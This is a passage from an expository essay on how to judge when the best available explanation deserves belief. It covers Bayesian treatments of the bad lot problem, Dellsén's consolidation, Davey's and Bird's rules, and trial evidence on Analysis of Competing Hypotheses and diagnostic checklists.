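| 0.1 | 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04 + 0.05) | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04 + 0.30) | 0.41 |
| Catch-all ignored | 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04) | 0.86 |

In every row, the flatmate's probability of guilt is six times the neighbour's. But it exceeds one half only if the catch-all's likelihood is below 0.4, and we can't determine that by comparing the two named suspects.

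The catch-all's likelihood is an average over everything it contains. It might contain a mouse, with a prior of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.7, and a mixture of other causes, with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.2. The average is then 0.6, as in the second row, and the mouse's posterior is 0.28/0.58, or 0.48, which is higher than the flatmate's 0.41. The residents can't calculate this average until they think of the mouse, and Bayes' rule doesn't provide a way to do that. A bonus for the best explanation they have would make things worse. Adding 0.1 to the flatmate, who is innocent, would raise the flatmate's probability from 0.41 to 0.50.

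Judging by the fault-tree experiments, people are likely to end up near the bottom row of the table.

Dellsén reaches the same conclusion from the formula. To calculate the probability of the brother's guilt, the detective would need the overall probability of the evidence, which depends partly on explanations that haven't occurred to her. She can't work that out from any feature of the three explanations she is comparing. Ranking the brother's guilt against the bare claim that he isn't guilty doesn't help either, for the reason Dellsén gave against Lipton.

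Dellsén allows an exception when there is good reason to think that every other explanation, including those nobody has thought of, would be so poor that it would add almost nothing to the bottom of the fraction. The probability of the leading hypothesis is then close to 1. Dellsén thinks this is true of the theory that matter consists of atoms, and says he is happy to disagree with Stanford about it. To use this exception, the residents would need some reason to believe that whatever they have overlooked would be very unlikely to take the cheese two nights running.

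## When is the best candidate good enough to believe?

Philosophers who amend inference to the best explanation (IBE) to meet the bad lot objection disagree about what people must know before they draw the conclusion and how strong the conclusion should be. Two cases show how their views differ, one in which the list of candidate explanations leaves out the true one and one in which the list includes it.

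The residents with the missing cheese have a bad list of candidate explanations. They rank the flatmate first, ahead of the pipes and a ghost, but a mouse took the cheese and it isn't on their list.

Bird's *Eliminative Abduction* describes a good list of candidate explanations. In June 1981, doctors reported that five homosexual men in California had a kind of pneumonia that otherwise appeared only in patients whose treatment had suppressed their immune systems. A month later, doctors reported that 26 young homosexual men had a skin cancer that normally affects men in their seventies. Researchers considered four explanations for the condition, later named AIDS. Recreational drugs might be damaging the immune system, repeated infections with familiar sexually transmitted diseases might be overloading it, or the cause might be an unknown bacterium or an unknown virus. The cause was a virus,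 now called HIV.

### Satisfactory by what standard?

Musgrave and Lipton let people infer the best explanation only if it is also satisfactory, or "good enough". The residents would find this condition hard to apply. The flatmate hypothesis doesn't explain the scratching in the wall, so they might call it unsatisfactory and keep looking. But they could just as easily blame the pipes for the scratching and the flatmate for everything else, and be satisfied with that. The condition is no easier to apply to AIDS. In 1981 the virus hypothesis didn't specify a particular virus, while the drug hypothesis specified a possible cause, the inhaled drugs called poppers, so a strict standard might have excluded the virus hypothesis, which was true.

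Dellsén argues that nobody could apply a minimum level of loveliness. People can see that a sun-centred model of the solar system needs fewer ellipses than an earth-centred one, but they can't measure how simple either model is on its own. A minimum that applied to every subject would also require comparing the simplicity of Newton's mechanics with that of the law of supply and demand.

It is also unclear how high the minimum should be. If only the loveliest possible explanation could pass, comparing candidates would be pointless. If the minimum were lower, a hypothesis could pass even when there was a lovelier one that nobody had thought of, and the bad lot problem would return.

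Schupbach reports that McCain and Poston allow people to infer the best explanation only if it is more probable than not. This is the right condition for belief, but anyone who can already tell that a hypothesis meets it has little need for inference to the best explanation. Davey raises the same objection to any standard high enough to justify belief by itself.

### Closer to the truth

The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers kept the comparison between explanations but weakened the conclusion. His rule is to infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. This can be correct even with a bad lot, because one false hypothesis can be closer to the truth than another. The AIDS researchers could have concluded that the virus hypothesis was closer to the truth than the drug hypothesis, and the residents can conclude that the flatmate hypothesis is closer than the pipe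 or ghost hypotheses.

It is hard to say whether the residents would be right. The flatmate hypothesis correctly implies that a living creature ate the cheese, but it implies nothing about the wall. The pipes hypothesis correctly places the noise inside the wall, but it implies nothing about the cheese. To use the rule, people need a way to weigh one partial truth against another.

People who use the rule also need to rank the candidates well. Under it, the geologists who preferred fixed continents to Wegener's moving ones would have wrongly concluded that fixed continents were closer to the truth. The rule also only compares candidates, so the residents couldn't use it to decide whether to accuse the flatmate.

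### Waiting for better rivals to turn up

Dellsén thinks that whether a hypothesis is "good enough" depends on how the inquiry has gone, not on how lovely the hypothesis is. His main example is the wave theory of light that Fresnel put forward between 1815 and 1818. It explained how light bends around the edges of objects, and it implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a disc's shadow, which François Arago confirmed. Even its critics agreed that it explained more than Newton's particle theory, which physicists had thought lovely enough to believe. If loveliness were all that mattered, they should have believed Fresnel's theory at once. But Brewster was still recommending it in 1837 "only as a temporary auxiliary". He complained that it couldn't explain why nitric acid gas absorbs light of some wavelengths and not others. Nearly all physicists accepted the core of the theory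 only in the early 1840s.

Dellsén thinks the delay was reasonable. When an accepted theory is replaced by one that nobody had thought of, people have reason to suspect that the new theory will be replaced in the same way. He calls the process that removes this suspicion explanatory consolidation, and he analyses it as a further inference to the best explanation. The fact to explain is that a hypothesis H is lovelier than every rival formulated so far. The optimistic explanation is that H is the loveliest explanation anyone could formulate, and the pessimistic one is that a lovelier explanation exists but nobody has formulated it. One of these must be true, so this second inference can't suffer from a bad lot. H is good enough to believe once the optimistic explanation is the better of the two.

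Two kinds of information can make the best candidate good enough to believe. One is new evidence that the candidate explains, which its rivals must then explain too. After astronomers observed in 1919 that the sun's gravity bends starlight, any rival to Einstein's theory had to explain the bending as well as everything else. The other is a failed search for a lovelier explanation, because if one existed, someone would probably find it sooner or later.

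Dellsén allows that one kind of support may be enough. Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittery motion of tiny particles in liquid may have ruled out every serious rival to the atomic theory. String theory, which nobody knows how to test directly, has to rely on the failure to find rivals.

The residents should not believe the flatmate hypothesis yet. They stopped at three candidates, so they have done nothing to consolidate it. The virus hypothesis was much better consolidated, because each new group of patients added something that any rival would also have to explain.

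The pessimistic explanation is harder to judge than it looks, because the existence of a lovelier explanation doesn't explain why nobody has found it. The residents would have to add a reason, such as that they haven't looked properly or that they believe mice never enter buildings. How good the pessimistic explanation seems depends on the reason they add, and people who fail to think of a mouse may also fail to think of why they missed it.

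Dellsén says that ordinary cases need no consolidation. In his example of a burglary, he thinks it obvious from the start that no other hypothesis could be better. But the woman whose door the police forced would have thought the same about burglary, and she would have been wrong.

People also can't settle on one explanation by consolidation when several known candidates are almost equally good. Biologists' best explanation of the origin of life is arguably that it began with self-copying RNA molecules, but in the three best alternatives it began with other nucleic acids. Dellsén proposes inferring only what the leading candidates have in common, which here is that life began with a nucleic acid. This is sensible if one of those candidates is true. The flatmate and ghost hypotheses both imply that no mouse took the cheese, so the residents could reach a false conclusion this way.

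### Would it stay the best?

Davey imagines waking up to a filthy kitchen. He is angry with one of his two roommates and blames that roommate before considering the other. His explanation is plausible, since anyone can make a mess, and it is the best he has considered because it is the only one. Requiring a minimum number of candidates wouldn't help, because an angry person could come up with seven before reaching the one that matters.

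His solution is to count an explanation as available if a person could easily think of it or learn of it, for instance by calming down, opening a textbook or asking a physicist in the room. Under this rule, a mouse is an available explanation, because almost any visitor would suggest one. The residents therefore have no right to think that the flatmate is the best available explanation, so they may not infer that the flatmate did it.

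Careful experts can still have a bad list of candidate explanations. In Davey's example, searchers look for Bigfoot in a forest that even experts know very little about. They search by day and night, in summer and winter, and with hidden cameras, but find no sign of it. The best available explanation is that no Bigfoot lives there. But suppose they keep coming across strange plants and animals they didn't expect. They can't assume that this explanation will still be the best after another year's work, so they shouldn't believe it yet.

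The final version of the rule therefore has two conditions. Davey holds that people are justified in believing a hypothesis if they are justified in believing both that it is the best of all the easily available explanations and that it would remain the best if inquiry continued freely.

To explain how a hypothesis can be judged against rivals that nobody has thought of, Davey appeals to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Such a test can exclude many rivals at once. If a detective can establish that a killer was under six feet tall, there is no need to investigate each tall person in town. Perrin likewise argued that if anything outside the liquid caused the particles' motion, the particles would move in a coordinated way, but they didn't.

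Because of the word "freely", a dictator who bans research does not make the current theories more credible. Davey treats natural obstacles differently. If an asteroid destroyed the forest, no new evidence would come from it, and he accepts that it would then be easier to justify believing that no Bigfoot had lived there. This is hard to accept, since the searchers would have learnt nothing new about Bigfoot, and an explanation can remain the best because the evidence against it has gone rather than because it is true.

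Davey himself also worries that passing a severe test may be enough to make a hypothesis worth believing. If so, his rule is safe, but only because anyone who meets its conditions already has enough reason to believe the hypothesis without it.

### Inference to the only explanation

Sherlock Holmes tells Watson to eliminate the impossible and accept whatever remains. Bird turns this into an argument, which he calls Holmesian inference:

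1. The fact has an explanation.
2. Only the hypotheses on the list could explain it.
3. The evidence has refuted all but one of them.
4. So the remaining hypothesis explains the fact.

This deduction is valid, and it doesn't require judging how lovely the hypotheses are. All the uncertainty is in the premises. The first premise, for example, would be false if the early cases of AIDS had been a coincidence, but that became too unlikely to believe as the number of cases grew.

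Bird thinks that Semmelweis reasoned in this way. Lipton presents the case as a choice of the loveliest explanation, but never says what made infection a lovelier explanation than the priest. Bird thinks no such comparison was needed. If the question is why more women died in the first ward than in the second, the evidence refutes overcrowding, the weather and the priest as explanations.

But the evidence established less than Semmelweis thought. It showed that something on the students' hands, which washing removed, caused the difference between the wards. It did not show that this was matter from corpses, or that such matter caused all childbed fever. Semmelweis explained the deaths in the second ward by saying that these women had infected themselves with decaying matter from their own bodies. If so, women who gave birth at home should have infected themselves just as often, but only about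 0.5 per cent of them died, compared with over 3 per cent in the second ward. Bird suggests that Semmelweis failed to convince his colleagues partly because he defended this broader claim.

The AIDS researchers could eliminate candidates in larger groups. In 1982 doctors found the condition in people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, and in people who had received blood transfusions, including a 20-month-old baby. The only habits these patients shared with the first ones were habits that almost everybody has, so no explanation based on lifestyle could be right, which left infection through blood. The clotting agent that haemophiliacs took had passed through a filter that removes bacteria, fungi and larger parasites, so whatever was infecting them had to be smaller. Bird doesn't think this quite proved that it was a virus, because there might be other infectious things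 of that size. The case became conclusive after Luc Montagnier isolated the virus in 1983.

Alex Broadbent, whose objection Bird reports, doubts that Semmelweis refuted the priest hypothesis. The priest's effect on the women might have been delayed, or his sudden absence might have alarmed them as much as his visits had. Both ideas fit the evidence, and Broadbent says they are just "incredibly unlovely". This seems right, and it means that elimination often depends on judging that the remaining excuses need not be taken seriously. Elimination still improves on ordinary ranking, because people can agree that an excuse is hopeless much more easily than they can agree which of two good explanations is better.

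### What explanatory merit is for

The explanatory virtues can still be useful if evidence is what eliminates hypotheses. In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, Woodward (2025) gives them a role that Peirce would have recognised. People can use them to judge which hypotheses are worth investigating, but need independent evidence to decide which to believe.

Woodward thinks that the fact that a hypothesis would explain something well if it were true is no reason to think it is true. He compares this with prediction. A formula that could forecast next year's weather from a single thermometer reading would be wonderful if it were accurate, but that is no reason to think it is accurate. Now suppose that people who take aspirin get rid of their headaches sooner. "Aspirin relieves headaches by a certain mechanism" would, if true, explain this better than "aspirin relieves headaches".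 But the observation gives no information about the mechanism, so it can't support that part of the hypothesis.

Simplicity also fails to justify belief in his next example. If two things tend to occur together, it is simpler to suppose that one causes the other than that some third thing causes both. Good scientists don't believe the first hypothesis just because it is simpler. They run an experiment that assigns the treatment at random, so that a third factor is unlikely to be responsible.

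Woodward also reinterprets some popular examples of IBE. Darwin argued that a false theory could hardly explain so many classes of facts, which sounds like an appeal to explanatory merit. But in the same passage he argued that organs without a function refute a rival theory, divine creation. Thomson wrote of his particles that he could "see no escape from the conclusion", which sounds like an argument by elimination.

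These examples make a good case against treating extra detail or simplicity as evidence. The position is less convincing about plausibility. In McCain's example, noodles have vanished from a fridge, and the candidate explanations are that a roommate took them or that thieves who steal only noodles did. Woodward says we needn't compare these explanations, because we know such thieves hardly exist, so the second is false. But if such thieves hardly exist, the second explanation is only improbable. He does allow evidence to eliminate a hypothesis by making it very improbable, but then people need priors again, along with some view about the explanations missing from the list.

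Elimination can't help the residents. The missing cheese rules out the pipes and background knowledge rules out the ghost, which leaves only the flatmate. If the residents think their list is complete, they will be even more confident of the wrong answer.

### Who says the list is complete?

Bird replies that people don't need to consider every possibility, only those that could easily have been true. Just before the 2008 American presidential election, it was correct to say that only McCain or Obama could win, although other names were on the ballot. On this view, the woman with the broken lock can know that a burglar came in even if she never considers Martians.

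That may be a good account of knowledge, but it doesn't show people whether they have it. Whether a mouse could easily have got in depends on the house, and residents who haven't thought of mice won't have checked.

Woodward suggests, more practically, that scientists can sometimes divide up the possibilities instead of listing them one by one. Physicists have a framework that describes theories of gravity using a few measurable numbers and principles. A test that confirms one of these principles excludes every theory that violates it, including those no one has written down. A randomised trial excludes unknown common causes in a similar way. The residents could do something like this by watching what happens to the cheese while the flatmate is on holiday.

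Such a division covers only theories that fit the framework. Woodward also makes the task easier by claiming less. In 1850 Einstein's theory was an unconceived rival to Newton's, and no evidence available then could have eliminated it. Woodward answers that scientists should treat Newton's theory as a claim about how things depend on each other in weak gravity and at low speeds. Einstein's theory makes nearly the same claim under those conditions, so the two don't compete.

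### When a failed search is evidence

If nobody can divide up the possibilities, the best evidence of completeness may be that scientists have looked for rivals and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when such a failure supports a theory. This evidence is unusual because the theory makes no predictions about whether scientists will think of another. The paper connects the failure to the theory through the number of serious alternatives. If there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and their existing theory is more likely to be right. So the failure makes it more probable that there are few alternatives, which raises the probability of the theory.

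How much it helps depends on how good the search was. Suppose that before anyone looks, the probability that a theory has no serious rival is 0.3. If there is a rival, a search will find it with probability s. After a failed search, the probability that there is no rival is:

0.3 / [0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − s)]

| Chance of finding a rival if there is one | Probability of no rival after a failed search |
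|---|---|
| 0 (nobody looked) | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |

Many research groups with the same blind spot may search little better than one, so their failure to find a better explanation is very weak evidence that none exists. It is also very weak evidence if the search needed instruments that don't exist, or if no one would fund it. Stanford suspects that modern science has this funding problem.

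Scientists may also fail to find an alternative because the problem is hard. Dawid and colleagues assumed that a problem's difficulty is unrelated to how many acceptable alternatives there are. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of their result without this assumption. So difficulty doesn't defeat the argument, but it does lower s, which can make the support very weak.

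The starting probability matters just as much. Someone who begins at 0.02 reaches only 0.17 after a search with a 0.9 chance of success, and someone who is certain that rivals exist never changes their estimate. Tushar Menon objected that the argument makes a significant difference only if people choose their starting probabilities in an implausible way. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that, from an empiricist's point of view, the proof can't convince anyone who didn't already accept that a theory can gain support without new observations.

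Dawid's reply seems right for a field where earlier theories went on to pass tests after similar searches. According to Dellsén, Dawid thinks physicists had reasons of this kind to believe in the Higgs boson before they detected it. Researchers in a field without such successes, or where nobody can check them, have no good way to set the starting probability. The argument is also only about whether a theory's next predictions will come true, which is a weaker claim than that the theory is true.

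### "One of these" and "both of these"

Schupbach keeps the old rule that people should always infer the best explanation, but he lets them combine hypotheses into new candidates. Doctors who had to choose a single hypothesis about the cause of a disease like Parkinson's would claim too much when they can't tell which cause is responsible, and too little when two causes worked together. Schupbach therefore lets "A or B" and "A and B" compete with A and B themselves. People should infer whichever scores highest on his measure, which is a compromise between fit and probability.

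For the joint explanation to beat A alone, B has to improve the fit by enough to pay for the extra claim:

P(e | A and B) / P(e | A) > 1 / P(B | e and A)

Suppose a patient has a gene that raises the risk of Parkinson's, and that exposure to pesticides makes the disease four times as probable as the gene alone does. The doctor should add pesticides to the explanation if the probability that this patient was exposed, given the gene and the disease, is above one quarter.

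He illustrates suspending judgement with a case that McCain and Poston devised. Of three coins, one is fair, one lands heads three times in four, and one lands tails three times in four. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it four times, getting two heads and two tails. The fair coin is the best single explanation, but its posterior probability is only 0.47. On Schupbach's measure (leaving out the logarithm), the fair coin scores 0.82, "fair or biased to heads" scores 0.90, and "any of the three" scores 1, so the best explanation leaves open which coin was picked. If the next four tosses also give two heads and two tails, the fair coin's posterior rises to 0.61 and its score to 1.06, making it the best explanation.

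By Bayes' rule, the score equals the posterior divided by the square root of the prior. So a hypothesis beats complete agnosticism, which scores 1, whenever its posterior is above the square root of its prior. For rare things, this threshold is very low. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has a disease that always causes a rash, and that 8 in 100 of the others have the rash for some other reason. A person with the rash has a probability of about 0.11 of having the disease, and the square root of the prior is 0.1. The disease scores 1.12 and "no disease" scores 0.89, so the disease ranks as the best explanation even though the probability that the person doesn't have it is about 0.89.

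Schupbach accepts that the winning explanation can be less probable than not, and gives an example where its probability is just under one half. He thinks people should sometimes risk error to gain an informative truth. But when the diagnosis has a probability of 0.11, the doctor should order a test rather than believe it. His measure is a good guide to when a second cause is worth adding, but it needs a further condition before we can use it to decide what to believe.

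Staying agnostic among the listed candidates also doesn't protect against a bad list. If the flatmate, the pipes and the ghost are all false explanations, then "the flatmate, the pipes or the ghost" is false too. In the coin example, "any of the three" is safe only because there are exactly three coins.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | The missing cheese | The cause of AIDS | What it changes |
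|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the best if satisfactory | Unclear without a standard | Unclear without a standard | Nothing definite |
| Infer that the best is closer to the truth (Kuipers) | The flatmate is closer than the pipes or the ghost | The virus is closer than its rivals | Weakens the conclusion |
| Infer what the leading candidates share (Dellsén) | No mouse took it, which is false | An infection causes it, if virus and bacterium lead | Weakens the conclusion |
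| Consolidate first (Dellsén) | Don't believe yet | Believe in the virus as evidence and failed searches mount up | Guards against poor generation |
| Best available, and would stay the best (Davey) | Don't believe, since a mouse is easily available | Believe in the virus once new rivals seem unlikely to beat it | Guards against poor generation |
| Infer the only one left (Bird, Woodward) | The flatmate, if the list looks complete | An infection, then a virus | Improves ranking |
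| Infer the best combination (Schupbach) | At most, "one of these", which is false | "Virus or bacterium" until the evidence separates them | Improves ranking and can weaken the conclusion |

Consolidation and Davey's rule tell people to withhold belief until they have reason to think that no important candidate is missing from the list. They don't supply the missing candidates. In the earlier example of 100 investigations, the truth was on the list in 40 cases and ranked first in 38. Perfect ranking would raise the number of true conclusions only from 38 to 40 of 100. A perfect test for incomplete lists would leave 40 conclusions, of which 38 were true. If the test caught only half of the 60 incomplete lists, people would draw 70 conclusions, of which 38, or 54 per cent, would be true. Even this mediocre test would therefore make people's conclusions more reliable than perfect ranking would,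 though in 30 cases they would have to admit that they didn't know.

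## Do structured methods help people generate and rank explanations?

Withholding belief is sensible when the list of candidate explanations is doubtful, but people may still want to know what happened. Scientists, intelligence officers and doctors have devised procedures that might help, either by adding candidates to the list or by comparing them more fairly. A procedure can do one without the other, and most trials have looked only at the comparison.

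### Families of hypotheses

In 1890 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin published *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*. Chamberlin thought that scientists grow fond of a theory as parents do of a child. He thought that treating the theory as provisional helps a little, but that a provisional theory easily becomes a ruling one. His remedy was to look for "every rational explanation" and develop each as impartially as possible. Having several hypotheses "distributes the effort and divides the affections".

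Chamberlin also thought that several of the hypotheses might be right at once. For example, rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust probably all shaped the Great Lakes.

This is mostly advice about generation, but it doesn't supply the explanations that haven't come to mind.

"Strong inference", which the biophysicist John Platt described in a 1964 article, is mainly a procedure for ranking explanations. According to *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference*, scientists devise alternative hypotheses, then design and carry out a crucial experiment that will exclude at least one of them. They repeat the process with finer versions of the remaining hypotheses.

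If the residents find that cheese still disappears while the flatmate is on holiday, and that the noises continue with the heating off, the ghost is the only explanation left. Most people would then look for one they had missed. So a ranking procedure can expose a bad list, provided that people test the candidates hard enough to refute them.

Platt argued that the habit explains why some scientists solve hard problems quickly, and pointed to successes such as Watson and Crick's work on DNA. Those examples can't show how well the method works, because we would also need to know how many people used it and failed. Critics have also complained that Platt idealised the fields he admired.

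### A matrix of evidence against hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, worried that intelligence analysts pick the answer they suspect, find that the evidence fits it, and stop. They don't notice that the same evidence fits other answers. Heuer's alternative, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), appears in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

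1. List the hypotheses, preferably by brainstorming with colleagues who see things differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
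5. Compare the columns. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and the pluses matter much less.
6. Check how the result would change if a few crucial pieces of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Say which future events would show that the conclusion was mistaken.

Only the first step and part of the fourth concern generating hypotheses. Heuer usefully warns against dropping a hypothesis just because there is no evidence for it yet. If an opponent is deceiving you competently, you shouldn't expect to see signs of deception, and the same is true of a husband who stages a burglary.

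Suppose the residents fill in a matrix for their three explanations. A plus means they would expect the evidence if the explanation were true, a minus that it would be surprising, a double minus that it would be very surprising, and a zero that it is irrelevant. The last column is for a fourth explanation, the mouse, which they haven't thought of.

| Evidence | Flatmate | Pipes | Ghost | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
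| Noises at night | + | + | + | + |
| Front door locked until morning | + | + | + | + |
| Cheese gone by morning | + | −− | + | + |
| Scratching inside the wall | − | + | + | + |
| No good evidence that ghosts exist | 0 | 0 | −− | 0 |
| Number of minuses | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The noises and the locked door fit every explanation equally well, so they don't favour the flatmate explanation, though the residents may feel that they do. If the noises have a probability of 0.9 on every explanation, Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's probability by 0.9 and then divides by a total that has shrunk by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. In Heuer's example, a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide which illness it is.

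The marks are too crude to show how strongly the evidence favours one explanation, though. If the noises had a probability of 0.9 under the flatmate hypothesis and 0.6 under the ghost hypothesis, both would get a plus, even though the evidence would favour the flatmate by three to two. Without the last row, the ghost would win, because none of the other evidence contradicts it. The prior enters the matrix only if someone remembers to add it as evidence.

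Removing the mouse column leaves the other three unchanged, because each mark depends only on one piece of evidence and one hypothesis. The flatmate then wins with a single minus. If the flatmate really were guilty and a branch had scraped the outside wall, the residents could fill in the same three columns and get the same winner. So the matrix looks the same whether or not it includes the true explanation. The single minus is only a weak hint that an explanation is missing, since true explanations often have some evidence against them. Several double minuses in every column would be a better reason to suspect this.

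### Trials with intelligence analysts

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether ACH stops people from favouring evidence for what they already believe. Their trial is better known from a 2008 article by one of the team, Paul Lehner, and colleagues. Twenty-four volunteers, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, considered three hypotheses about the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989: a crewman had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. Twelve filled in a matrix as they read, and the other twelve rated the evidence only at the end.

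The researchers checked whether people who were confident in a hypothesis after one round rated the next round's evidence as more favourable to it. Among volunteers without experience as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without the matrix, based on only five people, and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without the matrix and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

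Nobody knows for certain why the turret exploded, so this trial can't show whether the matrix led anyone to the truth. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, used a puzzle with a right answer. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average, into two groups. One group got half a day's training in ACH and was told to use it, while the other could work however it liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population and what percentage of its members had each of 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language.

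The right answer was the Conda tribe. Of the 25 trained analysts, 9 chose it (36 per cent), compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33 per cent). Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

The puzzle shows why counting minuses can be a poor way to rank. Suppose an analyst gives two minuses when only 10 per cent of a tribe match the man on a trait, one minus when 25 per cent do, and none for anything higher. The table compares the result with the probabilities, treating the 12 traits as independent.

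| Tribe | Share of population | Members per million who match on all 12 traits | Minuses | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 9.3 | 7 | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 4.1 | 7 | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 8.5 | 7 | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 3.8 | 7 | 31% |

All four tribes tie on minuses. Choosing the tribe that fits the man best breaks the tie in favour of the Acanda, who are the least probable of the four because they are so few. To get the right answer, the analysts had to combine the fit with the population shares, which are the priors here. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the shares, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. Ties appeared in the rankings of 20 of the 25 trained analysts, but in only 3 of the 16 full rankings from the untrained group.

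A defender of ACH could object that the trained analysts didn't really use it. Only 5 of them counted just the inconsistent evidence, and 9 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Dhami and colleagues reply that they were studying the method as analysts actually use it. The table also suggests that following the rule wouldn't have helped in this puzzle, which weakens the objection.

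None of this shows whether structured methods help people generate explanations, because the puzzle named all four tribes. Dhami and colleagues mention two earlier reports, on 27 junior engineers, that counted the hypotheses people came up with. People who used ACH didn't consistently do better than people who used one of two other techniques. In another study, groups of three students whose members started with similar beliefs showed more bias than groups whose members started with different ones. That fits Heuer's advice to brainstorm with people who see things differently, but there were only nine groups.

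### When more hypotheses make judgement worse

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, also report the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for the man belonging to each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the trained group. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100, at 98 and 95 per cent.

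So the same people gave sensible probabilities for two possibilities but impossible ones for four. Splitting a vague possibility into named ones may correct the neglect of unseen causes found in the fault-tree experiments, but it may also lead people to give those causes too much probability.

The trained analysts were much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings correlated 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. But their probability estimates weren't more accurate. They were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33 points on average.

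Mandel and colleagues had more success when they adjusted each analyst's numbers by the smallest amount that would make them add up to 100 per cent. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error by 35 per cent, and averaging the adjusted numbers of all 50 analysts cut it by 61 per cent. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts. Averaging also reduces the error of random numbers, by pulling them towards the middle, but only averaging the real analysts' numbers improved the ranking of the tribes.

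This looks like an easy and effective way to improve ranking, as long as the list is complete. Suppose one resident gives the flatmate 30 per cent, the pipes 5 per cent and the ghost 1 per cent. The total of 36 per cent isn't a mistake if the resident thinks the cause is probably something else. Forcing the numbers to add up to 100 would discard that judgement, which is the most sensible part of the resident's opinion.

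*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial of ACH from 2020, in which 191 law students investigated a suspect. Students trained in ACH judged the suspect's guilt no differently from students who had only read about bias, and only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix. The roughly half a dozen published experiments on ACH show little or no benefit overall.

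*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, criticizes Heuer's starting point, arguing that he traced bad analysis to psychological bias and said little about errors in the inference itself. It recommends teaching abductive reasoning. The tribe puzzle gives the criticism of Heuer some support, since an unbiased analyst could count the minuses correctly and still not know which tribe to choose. But teaching abduction would also need to be tested in a trial.

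### Considering the opposite and taking a second look

Dhami and colleagues think that simpler instructions have better evidence behind them. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston reported that people dismiss conflicting evidence less readily if they imagine how they would have reacted had it pointed the other way. A resident who thinks the flatmate's silence at breakfast looks guilty could ask herself whether cheerfulness would have looked guilty too. If so, she can learn nothing from the silence. In 2007 Williams and Mandel found that people judge probabilities more accurately when the question mentions both possibilities ("that it was the flatmate rather than not the flatmate") than when it mentions only one.

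In 2015 Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single training session with a video game, which measured players' bias and gave them feedback, still had an effect two months later.

These instructions help people judge the explanations they already have more fairly. They might also prompt people to look for new ones, because someone who seriously imagines that the flatmate is innocent has to wonder who else ate the cheese. But the studies that Dhami and colleagues cite measured how people treated evidence and probabilities, not whether they thought of new explanations.

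The equivalent in medicine is to deliberately reconsider a diagnosis. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reviewed the trials and found consistent benefits from guided reflection, in which doctors re-examine their reasoning about a case, and from rules that force them to stop and consider alternatives. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of tools that doctors could use at work and estimated a small improvement in accuracy.

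### Someone else's list

Doctors also use several kinds of checklist. Some only remind them to think. One from a 2026 review, *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, prompts doctors to consider threats to life, other possible diagnoses, whether the evidence is sufficient, and what might be influencing their judgement. Others list the features to check before accepting a diagnosis. According to *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, this kind has reduced errors in reading heart traces and in diagnosing faulty heart valves.

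Checklists can cause errors as well as prevent them. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists diagnosed patients from written descriptions. For a patient with an anxiety disorder, therapists without a checklist had about five times the odds of giving a wrong diagnosis rather than the right one. But for a patient with depression, therapists with a checklist were much more likely to conclude that nothing was wrong.

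A third kind of checklist addresses generation directly by listing possible diagnoses. The results have been mixed. *Diagnostic Errors*, a trial with trainee specialists, found no significant difference between trainees with and without such lists.

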